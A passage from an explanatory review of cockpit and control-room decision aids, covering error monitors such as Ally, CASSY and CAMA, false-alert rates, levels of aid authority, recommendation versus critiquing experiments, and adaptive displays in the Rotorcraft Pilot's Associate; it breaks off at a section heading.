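The group then added the ability to act and called the result Ally. The operator could delegate a small job, such as looking up a schedule, or a large one, such as setting up a whole satellite contact. Ally looked for faults in the data without being asked, but replaced equipment only on the operator's instruction. If the operator seemed to have overlooked a request from the system, Ally reminded them and offered to do the job. If the operator refused, it did not remind them again, because the designers did not want it to nag.

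Ten Air Force cadets ran the simulated centre both with a human assistant and with Ally. Performance did not differ significantly on 14 of the 16 measures. On the other two, the cadets did better with Ally, dealing faster with software failures that had stopped the flow of data and giving more correct answers to unscheduled requests for satellite contacts.

The second advantage came partly from one of Ally's weaknesses. Ally could not work out that a contact would become possible if the operator waited 30 seconds, so it sometimes wrongly rejected a request. The cadets knew it made such mistakes and checked its answers, and the checking led to more correct responses.

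These results are encouraging but do not prove that Ally is as good as a person. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed real differences. The researchers counted a result as significant at p < 0.10, so chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 16 independent comparisons. The experiment also does not show how much intent inference contributed, since Ally's constant fault-finding might have been useful without it.

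Researchers later built a version of OFMspert for the crew of a Boeing 727. Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, reports that it inferred the crew's intentions accurately but needed data that were not available digitally in real time. The satellite operators had typed commands or requested displays, so OFMspert received a record of every action. On an older airliner, a pilot may move a switch that sends no signal to a computer, so monitoring software could report a completed step as missing. Mitchell concluded that the method was not feasible for aircraft with little automation but was more promising for newer ones.

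### Scripts, hazards and models

A script is a list of the actions that belong to each phase of the work. Everett Palmer's group at NASA wrote a program that uses a script for the 727 and tested it on records from four simulator flights. Palmer reports in *Procedural Error Monitoring and Smart Checklists* that the program could detect errors in procedures but had trouble when crews did a procedure out of its usual sequence. The second version therefore tries to link an unexpected action to a procedure that the crew should already have finished or should not yet have started. If a crew begins the landing checklist early, for instance, the program can recognise the steps as part of that checklist.

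A script can show the operator exactly which step is missing. But *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems* describes a script-based monitor that dealt mainly with routine slips during checklists. In the Atlanta incident, a script that only recorded use of the heading knob would have detected no error.

Skidmore, Zenyuh and colleagues (1995), in *Dual use applications of hazard monitoring*, designed the Hazard Monitor to help operators recover from hazardous situations rather than to prevent the original error. It sends a message when it predicts a harmful consequence, such as a broken operating rule or the loss of equipment, and is silent when operations are normal. At Atlanta, such a monitor could have reacted to the drift towards the parallel approach without determining how the drift began.

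The aid would still have needed to know something about what the crew intended, because leaving the beam is correct if they have abandoned the approach. Skidmore and colleagues therefore adjust the timing and content of each message to the activity in progress. Waiting for a hazard also leaves less time for recovery, so this design suits errors whose effects develop slowly.

A third design compares what happens with a model of the machine or the crew. Chien, Brew and colleagues (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Error Prevention*, proposed an early monitor of this kind for airliners. It combined knowledge of the goals of each phase of flight, aerodynamics, manoeuvres and the aircraft's subsystems. For example, all the fuel that leaves the tanks should reach the engines, so a mismatch along the way suggests a leak. The monitor could similarly detect that an autopilot holding its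 heading will not follow a runway beam, perhaps before the aircraft has drifted. It could notify the crew but not act on the aircraft. A model can cover situations for which nobody has written a script, but it takes far more work to build and check.

### CASSY and its successor

The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich and the aircraft company Dornier developed the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), which combined a model of the flight with a model of the crew. *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor* (Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose, 1995), written for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, describes how it worked. CASSY had models of how a normal pilot behaves, how pilots behave in hazardous situations and, for some parts of a flight, how an individual pilot differs from the norm. It used the flight plan to work out what the crew should be doing and gave a spoken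 warning if they did something else.

When a pilot left the planned route, CASSY evaluated possible reasons until one was clearly the most likely. It then prompted the pilot to confirm that reason, such as avoiding a thunderstorm. If the pilot agreed, CASSY revised the plan and checked later actions against the new version.

Robson and colleagues describe a half-hour demonstration in the Munich simulator. CASSY detected a simulated engine failure immediately and displayed several alternative flight plans. Its weakest point was following air traffic control. It had no data link to the controller, so it had to extract each instruction from the pilot's spoken reply. If it missed one, a pilot who correctly obeyed the controller would appear to CASSY to be departing from the plan. The speech system recognised 85–90% of the pilots' commands at the first attempt, and pilots needed three or four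 flights to get used to its vocabulary.

The developers tested CASSY in a real aircraft in June and July 1994. Robson and colleagues called the tests successful and concluded that the developers had shown CASSY to be feasible, provided that reliable speech recognition and a data link became available. Showing that CASSY detects errors reliably would also require counting the errors it caught, the errors it missed and its false alarms. The developers said CASSY was hard to test because it could encounter so many different situations.

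CASSY's military successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), classifies each departure from expected behaviour as either an error or an intent (Lenz and Onken, 2000, *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*). It responds to an error with a warning and a proposed correction, and to an intent by adapting its plan to match, which saves the pilot the work of explaining. But if CAMA mistakes an error for a new intent, the error becomes part of the plan, and later checks against that plan will not find it. Asking the pilot, as CASSY does, gives the pilot a chance to prevent this.

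Ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew three simulated missions with CAMA and rated it as improving safety and efficiency. Flight tests followed in March 2000. The ratings are evidence that the pilots accepted CAMA, but they could not reflect errors that neither the pilots nor the system noticed.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even when a monitor is accurate, most of its alerts can be false, because correct actions far outnumber errors. Suppose an operator makes one error in every 200 actions, and a monitor detects 95% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct actions. In 20,000 actions, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 errors and flags 398 of the 19,900 correct actions. Only 95 of the 493 alerts, about 19%, are for real errors. On average, the operator gets about five alerts per 200 actions, and about four of them are false.

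The table shows what several changes would do to this imaginary monitor.

| Design | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Detects every error | 100 | 398 | 20% |
| Flags only 0.2% of correct actions | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| Waits for a second clue, present in 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones | 76 | 40 | 66% |
| Alerts only if it predicts serious harm, as in 20% of real cases and 2% of false ones | 19 | 8 | 70% |

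Detecting more errors hardly helps, because nearly all the unwanted alerts come from correct actions. Reducing false alerts helps greatly, but may require a designer to add many valid methods to the model. If the monitor waits for a second clue, it misses more errors and alerts later. It can also concentrate on steps that people often get wrong. For a step with an error rate of 1 in 20, about 71% of the original monitor's alerts would be correct.

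Alerting by consequence reduces interruptions the most, from 493 to 27, but it also leaves 76 detected errors unreported. This is reasonable if those errors stay harmless. However, two small errors can be dangerous together, so the monitor should keep a record of unreported errors and update its prediction of harm as the situation changes. That prediction needs to be accurate, because the monitor gives no alert for an error it wrongly classes as harmless.

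Repairing faulty equipment would not remove most of these false alerts. Robson and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which come from a fault in the warning system, from nuisance alarms, which occur when the system works to its specification but the pilot is flying an accepted safe procedure. Early ground proximity warning systems produced so many nuisance alarms that some crews disconnected them or ignored a real warning. A later version produced far fewer, and one airline reported none in 18 months. Designers then added a map of the terrain, which lets the computer check the ground ahead of the aircraft as well as below it.

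### From silence to correction

The table lists six ways an aid can respond when it suspects an error, in order of the authority they use. In the example, the operator of the imaginary refinery enters a command to reduce the coolant while the reactor is overheating.

| Response | What the refinery aid does | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Records the command and keeps checking | The error is harmless, or the operator is likely to notice it in time |
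| Show | Displays the predicted temperature | The operator has time to look and can judge what it means |
| Warn | Sounds an alert about the reactor | Harm is likely, and the operator can still prevent it |
| Ask for confirmation | Holds the command until the operator confirms it | The action is hard to undo, and a short delay is safe |
| Block | Refuses the command | The action is almost never right in this situation, and refusing it is safe |
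| Correct | Increases the coolant | The operator cannot respond in time, and the right action is clear |

The first three leave the operator's command alone. Asking for confirmation uses more authority because nothing happens until the operator answers. CASSY's question about the thunderstorm was less restrictive because the aircraft kept turning while the pilot answered. A request for confirmation works best when it is rare and states the consequence, because people who see the same question all day learn to press "yes" without reading it.

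Blocking an action requires stronger evidence than warning about it. With the original monitor, a rule that blocked every flagged action would stop about four correct actions for each error. Assuming that blocking an error prevents all its harm, the rule is worthwhile only if the average error does more than about four times as much harm as blocking a correct action. Blocking also can't prevent omissions, because there is no command to refuse.

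To correct an error, the aid must infer what the operator should have done, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. The captain who entered a false anti-ice setting wanted an earlier descent. An aid that corrected the entry would have made it accurate but defeated the captain's purpose. Correction is safer when nearly every plausible intention calls for the same action, as with Inagaki's proposal to retract the speed brakes when a pilot applies full thrust to avoid the ground.

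A gentler response, such as an early caution, is not always better. A rival system gave early cautions, but the French company Dassault Electronique left them out of its ground collision system because its designers found that pilots who got a caution 60 seconds ahead tried to investigate the cause instead of avoiding the terrain. Whether to give an early caution depends on what the operator can usefully do with the extra time.

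Aids for the same task can also have different levels of authority. Palmer planned to compare four electronic checklists. The simplest recorded the completed steps. The others successively added monitoring of the crew's actions, automatic control of the checklist, and automatic execution of the steps. Such a comparison can show whether catching omissions is enough or whether crews also benefit from having the steps done for them.

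### Learning from operators' behaviour

Newer methods try to predict errors before they happen. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the records that a plant's control system already keeps could predict how well operators respond to alarms, without eye trackers or head sensors, which operators may find intrusive. In the study, 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. The measures included how quickly participants switched a valve to manual control, how many displays they opened and how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged.

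Amazu and colleagues used two statistical methods to predict error. Logistic regression gives each measure a weight and converts the total into a probability of error. A Bayesian network also represents how the measures depend on each other and can still make a prediction when some of them are missing. The researchers report that some of the measures were predictive. However, many of the measures cover a whole scenario, and a live aid would have to predict error from the first few minutes to leave time for help.

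The meaning of a measure can also change with the equipment. The researchers suggest that acknowledging many alarms may mean an operator has not recognised the critical one. But in the hardest scenario, participants with an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms acknowledged more alarms than those without one, and made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034). That difference in errors was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a model trained with one alarm system could misjudge operators who use another.

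Amazu and colleagues cite a study of control room crews in which software estimated workload from speech and system records. The software was 61% accurate for crews and averaged about 72% when the researchers trained it for a single operator. A personal model may therefore be better, but it needs data from each operator and could learn to treat that person's bad habits as normal.

Current AI can take over some of the work that earlier designers did by hand. CASSY could recognise only a limited vocabulary that changed with the phase of flight, but current speech and language models can transcribe ordinary radio calls and extract the instructions. A language model can also read manuals and draft a list of functions, tasks and valid methods for engineers to check. The obstacle on the 727 was dials and switches that send no digital signal, which cameras and image recognition could read.

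DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports the first crewed flights of an AI assistant from the European project DARWIN. The partners tested it in simulated emergencies on several flights. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes an earlier European project that inferred the crew's workload, intentions and situation awareness from their behaviour and used the results to propose who should do which task. Thirteen pilots took part in its two rounds of validation.

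The same action can serve different purposes, and better software does not remove that ambiguity. An operator who opens a schedule to plan ahead leaves the same record as one who opens it to find a replacement. Records are also a weak basis for detecting errors, because they show what operators usually do rather than what they should do. If most crews skip a check, a model trained on their flights will predict that the next crew will skip it too. Dangerous errors are rare in recordings. At one error per 200 actions, a recording of 20,000 actions contains only 100 errors, most of them probably harmless. Developers therefore need simulators to produce enough serious errors for training and testing, and to produce unusual but correct actions for measuring how often the monitor raises false alarms.

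## Proposing plans: recommendations, critiques and displayed limits

An error monitor responds to what an operator has already done, but other aids help while the operator is still deciding what to do. A recommending aid works out a plan, which the operator accepts or rejects. A critiquing aid comments on a plan the operator proposes. A constraint-based display shows the limits within which any plan is safe, and the operator chooses a plan inside them. The operator can have full authority with all three, but does a different share of the thinking with each.

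### A plant upset with each kind of help

Suppose the reactor at the imaginary refinery starts producing too much heat. It now produces 1.2 units of heat for every 1% of its normal feed, and the coolant removes 1 unit for every 1% of its normal flow. With both at 100%, the reactor produces 120 units and the coolant removes only 100, so the temperature rises. To stop the rise, the operator must keep 1.2 times the feed percentage at or below the coolant percentage. The pumps can normally raise the coolant flow to 110%.

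- **Recommendation.** The aid proposes raising the coolant to 110% and cutting the feed to 90%. The reactor would then produce 108 units and lose 110.
- **Critique.** The operator plans to raise the coolant to 110% and leave the feed alone. The aid warns that the temperature would still rise, and that the feed has to be below about 92%.
- **Displayed limits.** The aid draws a graph of feed against coolant and shades the safe combinations. The operator picks one, perhaps 80% feed and 100% coolant because another unit needs cooling water too.

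Suppose a maintenance crew has isolated a pump, limiting coolant flow to 90%, and the aid has no record of this. An operator who follows the recommendation ends up with 90% feed and 90% coolant, and the reactor overheats. An operator who remembers the pump can reject the recommendation but has to start again without help. With critiquing, the same operator could propose 70% feed and 90% coolant, and the aid would correctly classify it as safe. The graph wrongly shows coolant flows above 90% as available, but its boundary is still correct at 90% coolant, so the operator can read off the maximum feed there, which is 75%.

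The graph is more robust here only because the error concerns the pump. If the aid had underestimated the heat from the reactor, the boundary would be wrong everywhere, and the critique and the recommendation would be wrong too. Reading a graph also takes longer than accepting a plan.

### Woods's objections and the replies

In 1986 David Woods criticised aids that work out an answer on their own and present it to the operator. According to Mitchell's summary, Woods thought that designers of such aids concentrate on getting users to accept the answer. He thought that some even add a placebo by letting users enter facts that the users consider important but the program is not designed to use.

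One objection to aids that recommend answers is that operators are responsible for the outcome but may have no practical power to disagree. If they can only accept or reject an answer, they may come to always do one or the other. Operators who always reject the aid's answers lose its benefits, and those who always accept them are no longer doing the job they are there for. Woods called this the "responsibility/authority double-bind".

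A designer can respond by giving operators more than two choices. If the refinery operator can tell the aid about the isolated pump and get a new plan, the operator can disagree without having to work alone. This solves the technical problem but doesn't remove pressure from the organisation. An operator who wrongly overrules a usually reliable aid may have to justify that decision more than one who followed bad advice. The interface can't change this, so the company has to address it through its policies.

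Woods also doubted that people are good at telling correct machine answers from incorrect ones. People may need to take part in reaching a decision to judge it well. Operators can learn where an aid is weak, as the Air Force cadets did when they checked Ally's answers about satellite contacts. But Ally made a recognisable kind of mistake and the cadets had time to check, so their example is weaker evidence that operators can catch a new kind of error under time pressure.

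The remaining objection is that operators who depend on an aid's answers lose the skill they will need when it fails, which is close to Bainbridge's argument about manual control. Experiments could measure whether operators need regular practice without the aid. For this purpose, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as the average outcome when people lose an aid they have had for every earlier decision, minus the average outcome if they had never had it. If operators who have never had an aid choose well in 80% of upsets, and comparable operators who lose theirs after a year choose well in 70%, the effect is −10 percentage points. It could be positive if the aid has taught them something.

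Few trials can detect whether recommendations cause a loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm repeatedly. A loss of skill is plausible, but its size is mostly unknown.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer designers 14 rules of thumb, including deferring to people and using the "minimum viable technology assertiveness". By that second standard, a designer would have the aid recommend a plan only where a critique or a display of limits is not enough. Jalaeian and colleagues drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them. This process can show that designers find the rules usable, but not that operators perform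 better with the resulting aids.

### Advice that operators did not use

Mitchell reports that in three experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the 1980s, none of the advice-giving systems improved overall performance, mainly because users did not ask for the advice or did not take it. Woods worried about the opposite problem, operators who accept too much advice. In one experiment, the aid automatically recommended the next procedure, which annoyed people so much in a pilot study that the researchers had to tone it down. In the other two, users had to request advice and rarely did, although there was no penalty for asking.

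Mitchell notes that all three aids gave the impression of knowing everything about the task. She contrasts them with a display from the same university that selected information to suit the operator's current job and left the decisions to the operator. That display improved performance, and users did not object to it. The contrast fits Woods's view that a machine should help people reach a decision instead of making it for them. But the experiments used different tasks and aids, so something other than the style of help may explain the results. Wang and Baiocchi make the related point that when a trial finds no benefit, the advice may be good but delivered in an unhelpful way.

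### How an early suggestion affects the search

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave pilots suggestions that were much harder to ignore. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each replanned four flights around bad weather. They used one of three versions of the same planning tool, with ten pilots per version:

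- **Sketching only.** The pilot built a route by clicking on points on a weather map. The computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The pilot had both of these functions, but the computer also displayed a route of its own at the start. According to the forecast, this route avoided all turbulence and rain.

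In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route passed close to the storm's forecast position, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose it. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched routes without suggestions chose the same route, and six stayed further from the storm. Four of these ten worked out routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 did.

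Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version led pilots to look at. Pilots using the sketching version had to choose every leg. At the point where the route could turn towards Chicago, they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the complete route on a national map, where it seemed fine. All the chosen routes were reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm in this case.

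In the second case, the suggestions helped. A northern route had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north.

The researchers designed the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the computer would make a poor suggestion. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and, with its strictest settings, proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Four of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions chose this route, compared with three of those who had suggestions on request and one of those who only sketched routes.

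The groups are so small that these numbers are weak evidence on their own. A difference at least as large as that between one in ten and four in ten would occur by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative. Nine out of ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route in detail, a higher share than in the other groups, and they did not accept the computer's route blindly. Several rejected a western route solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

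The suggestion had therefore become the default, which pilots kept unless an alternative looked clearly better. Telling pilots to consider more options would not solve this, because the problem was not too little searching. Planning the whole route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. One sketching pilot chose the poor eastern route leg by leg, without comparing it with a western one. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the storm and used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route required.

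The last case had no clearly best answer. Going north around a storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly in that direction. Pilots in every group disagreed about whether the saving was worth it. Layton and colleagues concluded that operators need tools for making their own plans even when the computer provides one. They also proposed displaying the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose, but warned that pilots might then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

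A difference in effort may explain why these results differ from Georgia Tech's. Most of the Georgia Tech users had to interrupt their own work to ask for advice, whereas the pilots with automatic suggestions were shown a complete route before they had done any work, and replacing it took effort.

### Displaying limits to helicopter pilots

In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) compared a recommendation with a display of limits, both based on the same calculation. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator at Delft University of Technology. They had to reach a series of targets by the shortest safe route, avoiding circles of bad weather and watching their reserve fuel. Each pilot used a plain map, a map with a recommended route, and a map with limits.

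The program calculated only routes with at most one turn between the helicopter and the target. It laid a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area and tested each as a possible turning point. It discarded points whose routes entered bad weather and calculated the distance each remaining route would add. The advisory display drew the shortest of these routes. The constraint-based display highlighted all the safe turning points and let the pilot choose one.

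The constraint-based display also drew ellipses to show how much distance a detour would add, so a pilot could see roughly which gaps the reserve fuel allowed. Each ellipse has the helicopter and the target as its foci, so a route that turns at any point on it has the same total length. If the target is 10 km away, a turn anywhere on the first ellipse makes the journey 11 km. Halfway along, this ellipse is √(5.5² − 5²), or about 2.3 km, from the direct line. A detour that adds 4 km can pass 4.9 km from the line.

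The researchers then created two situations that the calculation could not handle. In one, the shortest route went through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map, but the program ignored it and recommended a route straight through it. The table shows how many pilots chose the best route.

| Situation | Plain map | Recommended route | Displayed limits |
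|---|---|---|---|
| Gap that needs two turns | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather that the program ignores | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The difference between displays is statistically significant for the gap (p < 0.01), but the difference for the new weather is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The pilots could see that the recommended route crossed the new weather, and none had to follow it exactly. Half of them still went around the weather on the side the program had suggested, which was the longer way.

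Poor choices in this experiment carried a distance penalty, and sometimes led pilots to misjudge their fuel. Fuel predictions were analysed for seven pilots. When the new weather appeared, three of them expected to complete the leg with the recommended route on display but ran out of fuel, compared with one with displayed limits and none with the plain map. This difference could be due to chance. On the course without new weather, by contrast, with the recommended route on display, pilots never overestimated how much of the whole course they could finish. They did so four times with the plain map and five times with displayed limits.

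The experiment provides stronger evidence against flawed recommendations than for displaying limits. Pilots made good decisions in 14 of 16 cases with the constraint-based display, and in the same number with the plain map. Some pilots found the constraint-based display hard to learn or said it required too much work, and some never used it to set a turning point. More training might have helped, but a display that needs a lot of attention is a poor choice for an overloaded operator.

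The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, especially when new weather had made its recommended route obviously wrong. Their ratings of their situation awareness did not differ significantly between displays, perhaps because they could not account for better routes they had not noticed. A designer who relied on the pilots' opinions would have chosen the display that produced the worst decisions. However, the program failed on half of the legs in the analysis, far more often than a manufacturer would accept. The results therefore show how pilots respond to flawed recommendations, but they do not establish whether recommendations do more harm than good over a year of normal flying.

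### Critiquing the operator's own plan

An aid that critiques plans doesn't give operators a default, because they have to think of a plan before it comments. According to DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, a critiquing system can comment on a partial solution as well as a finished one. Because it can work with limited knowledge, it suits open-ended problems for which nobody can program in everything relevant. It also suits users who are unwilling to give up the decision.

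The clearest experimental result comes from a medical laboratory. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing system with technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood, a check that helps hospitals find compatible blood for transfusions. Across four cases, technologists with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often than a group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that critiquing can prevent errors by trained people. It does not show that critiquing is better than recommending, because no group received recommendations. The technologists also worked on a problem that did not change while they thought about it.

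A pilot or plant operator may have to act before finishing a plan. *Critiquing* (1996) describes TraumaTIQ, a system for doctors treating severe injuries, which comments on a plan while the doctor is still forming it and carrying it out. It can respond to a possible error from partial information. In an evaluation, its assessments of treatment plans significantly predicted medical judges' overall ratings of the cases. Its assessments therefore reflect some of what experts consider good or bad care, but this result does not show that doctors treat patients better when they use the system.

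Whether critiquing produces better plans than recommending depends on how well operators handle the aid's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews working alone choose a good plan in 85 of 100 upsets and an aid does so in 90. If the aid recommends first, the crews accept its 90 good plans and end up with those plus one more for each of the 10 bad plans they replace with a good one.

Suppose the crews plan first, and 15 of their 100 plans are poor. If the aid objects to 90% of the poor plans and the crews correct 80% of those, about 11 become good. If it also wrongly objects to 10% of the 85 good plans and the crews turn a fifth of those into poor ones, about 2 are lost. Critiquing then gives about 94 good plans in 100. Recommending does equally well if crews replace about 4 of the 10 bad recommendations with good plans.

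The experimental results fall on both sides of that figure. Six of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions avoided the poor route to San Antonio. In the Delft study, pilots with a recommended route found the best alternative in 6 of 16 cases, or about 38%. The samples were small and the tasks differed, so these results do not establish which method is more accurate. Critiquing requires operators to have time to make a plan and some idea of where to start. An operator who has neither may do better with a recommendation.

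### Alternatives with risks in the A-PiMod cockpit

The European project A-PiMod, which ran from 2013 to 2016, let pilots compare their current plan with an alternative. CORDIS describes how the prototype worked:

1. A rule-based program identified the current phase of flight and looked up the alternatives stored for that phase.
2. A pilot used a tablet to request a risk assessment of one alternative.
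3. The software compared the weather, the state of the aircraft and crew, and other conditions with a database of hazards that the airline had prepared in advance. It followed each hazard through the possible chains of events, taking account of safeguards, and combined the probability and severity of each outcome.
4. The tablet showed the risks of the current plan and the alternative side by side, in five colours from green to red.
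5. The pilot activated the alternative or kept the current plan.

Cahill, Callari and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, write that the crew did not have to follow the system's proposals and remained accountable for their decisions. Pilots could override the system except in certain critical situations, such as when a pilot was incapacitated. The crew had less freedom over the division of work, since the software could immediately assign a task to the automation if the task became critical enough.

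A side-by-side comparison is close to what Layton and colleagues had proposed, and it gives pilots a reason to examine both plans. But pilots had to request the assessment, and the Georgia Tech experiments suggest that busy people may not do so. The colours also reflect only the hazards in the airline's database, so a route may be green because it is safe or because nobody entered the danger that threatens it. Layton's computer had a similar limit, since it recommended a route without accounting for possible errors in the forecast.

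The pilots who tried A-PiMod considered it helpful, and CORDIS reports an estimated 43% reduction in the accident rate. The estimate came from workshops where pilots and other experts judged how the concept would change the probability of events in an aviation risk model. The participants knew what the system was meant to do, and no experiment has measured such a reduction.

### Assistants based on language models

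A-PiMod needed stored alternatives and a prepared database of hazards, but a language model can work from manuals and ordinary sentences. The refinery operator could tell it that a pump is isolated and ask for another plan, or describe a plan and ask what is wrong with it. The same assistant could therefore both recommend and critique plans. Its usefulness depends on whether its answers are correct and on what operators do with them, which require different tests.

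Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in images, and tested its answers. It runs without an internet connection because the analysts may not send secret material over outside networks. When a user asks a question, the software finds the 20 most similar passages in its manuals, ranks them again with a slower and more precise method, and gives the language model at most five. The model answers from these and cites its sources so the analyst can check them.

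In a study by Dantas and colleagues, four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of electromagnetic waves and antennas and could consult the manual. The assistant took the same test separately. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts averaged 26.5 minutes and the assistant needed 7.1. The assistant used small models that run on a laptop, so its score does not measure what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

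The analysts never used the assistant, so the test does not measure how well they would perform with it. Together they could score 10 if the analysts and the assistant get different questions wrong and the analysts can tell which answers to believe. If both miss the same questions, the assistant would save time without improving accuracy. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report without AI and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, which gives the researchers a baseline for their planned comparison of manual and assisted work.

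A comparison of that kind for pilots and plant operators would also need a time limit and a situation that keeps changing. It should include upsets in which the assistant is wrong, and vary whether the assistant's plan appears before or after the operator proposes one. A model that answers in seconds can easily show its plan first, and that order made the poor route to San Antonio a default.

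## Reconfiguring displays for the task at hand

An aid that selects what the operator sees can influence a decision without proposing a plan. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, for example, software that set the scale of the weather map could have changed the pilots' choice of route without operating the controls.

Changing a display is therefore an exercise of authority, and operators can find it hard to check. They know what a recommendation was when they reject it, but if software removes a reading from the screen, they may not realise there is anything to object to.

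### Who changes the display

Like other automation, a display can be adaptable, as when the operator zooms a map, or adaptive, as when the map zooms by itself. Some designs fall between the two. Abeloos, Mulder and van Paassen, in *The Applicability of an Adaptive Human-Machine Interface in the Cockpit*, divide a change into four steps: starting it, proposing what to change, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The pilot or the computer can take each step, which gives 16 combinations. Many make little sense, such as a computer that decides on a change and leaves the pilot to make it. The table shows the six that remain. It omits the last step, which the computer usually takes.

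| Who starts | Who proposes | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Computer | Computer | A collision advisory sounds, and the map zooms in to a range of 10 nautical miles |
| Computer | Computer | Pilot | After the conflict, the computer suggests a range of 100 nautical miles, and the pilot agrees |
| Pilot | Computer | Computer | The pilot begins the approach, and the display switches to a three-dimensional view of the flight path |
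| Pilot | Computer | Pilot | The pilot asks for a less crowded map and agrees to hide traffic more than 2,000 feet above or below |
| Computer | Pilot | Pilot | The computer reports an aircraft beyond the edge of the map, and the pilot zooms out |
| Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | The pilot adjusts the brightness |

Abeloos and colleagues think that fully automatic display changes generally conflict with keeping the pilot in control, but accept them when time is critical. They would teach crews every such change in training and let pilots reverse it. They rule out continuous adjustment because a display that keeps changing would disrupt the pilot's understanding of the situation. They argued from examples and did not test these rules with pilots.

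### How the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate chose a display

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate could change all three main screens in front of each crew member without asking. It could not invent new layouts. Military cockpit displays follow strict conventions so that pilots can transfer their training from one aircraft to another, and the designers limited the software to familiar pages, symbols and windows. Miller describes how its display manager worked:

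1. **Find the active tasks.** The software had a network of every task the crew could perform in the aircraft. Events and the pilots' actions started and ended tasks, and intent inference added any that the crew seemed to have begun on their own.
2. **Assign them.** It considered the divisions of work between the two pilots and the automation that the crew had approved before the mission.
3. **Rank the information needs.** Each way of doing a task had a list of what the pilot needed to know, in order of priority.
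4. **Choose the presentation.** The software selected pages, symbols, window positions and a map scale, and served the most important tasks first.
5. **Score the result.** It estimated the pilots' workload and added penalties for missing information, unstable displays and departures from what pilots expected.
6. **Try again.** If time allowed, it looked for a better arrangement, then sent the best one to the cockpit.

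It repeated these steps whenever the set of active tasks changed, but only occasionally did the crew see anything different.

In one of Miller's examples, a crew on a reconnaissance mission unexpectedly meets an enemy. Until then the map has covered a wide area and shown routes and checkpoints. The software now zooms in, removes most of the navigation symbols and adds threat symbols, including the area the enemy's weapons can reach. The other two screens generally show a sensor page and a flight page. When the crew decides to attack, the copilot's flight page may change to a weapons page. A window then opens on the map with a recommended combat position and its scores on nine criteria. The software places the window where it hides as little as possible or, if the map is full, where it covers only the less important symbols.

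The scoring step determines how readily the display changes. The table shows a simplified version of this step, with invented penalties, for the copilot's screens at the start of the attack. The option with the lowest total penalty is selected.

| Arrangement | Missing information | Unexpected change | Workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sensor, map and flight pages | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
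| Replace the flight page with the weapons page | 5 | 5 | 12 | 22 |
| Replace the map with the weapons page | 25 | 15 | 12 | 52 |

The software would replace the flight page. If the designers multiplied the penalty for unexpected changes by ten, the new arrangement would score 67 and the old pages would stay. The weights therefore limit the software's authority, although pilots may never see them.

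All of this depends on the software inferring the right task. Earlier associates gave pilots no direct way to see or correct the inferred task, so the designers added a panel of four small text buttons. These showed the overall state of the mission and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task. This corrects the cause of a wrong display. If the pilot only changes the page by hand, the software still has the wrong task and may make another unsuitable change.

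### The 1998 simulation

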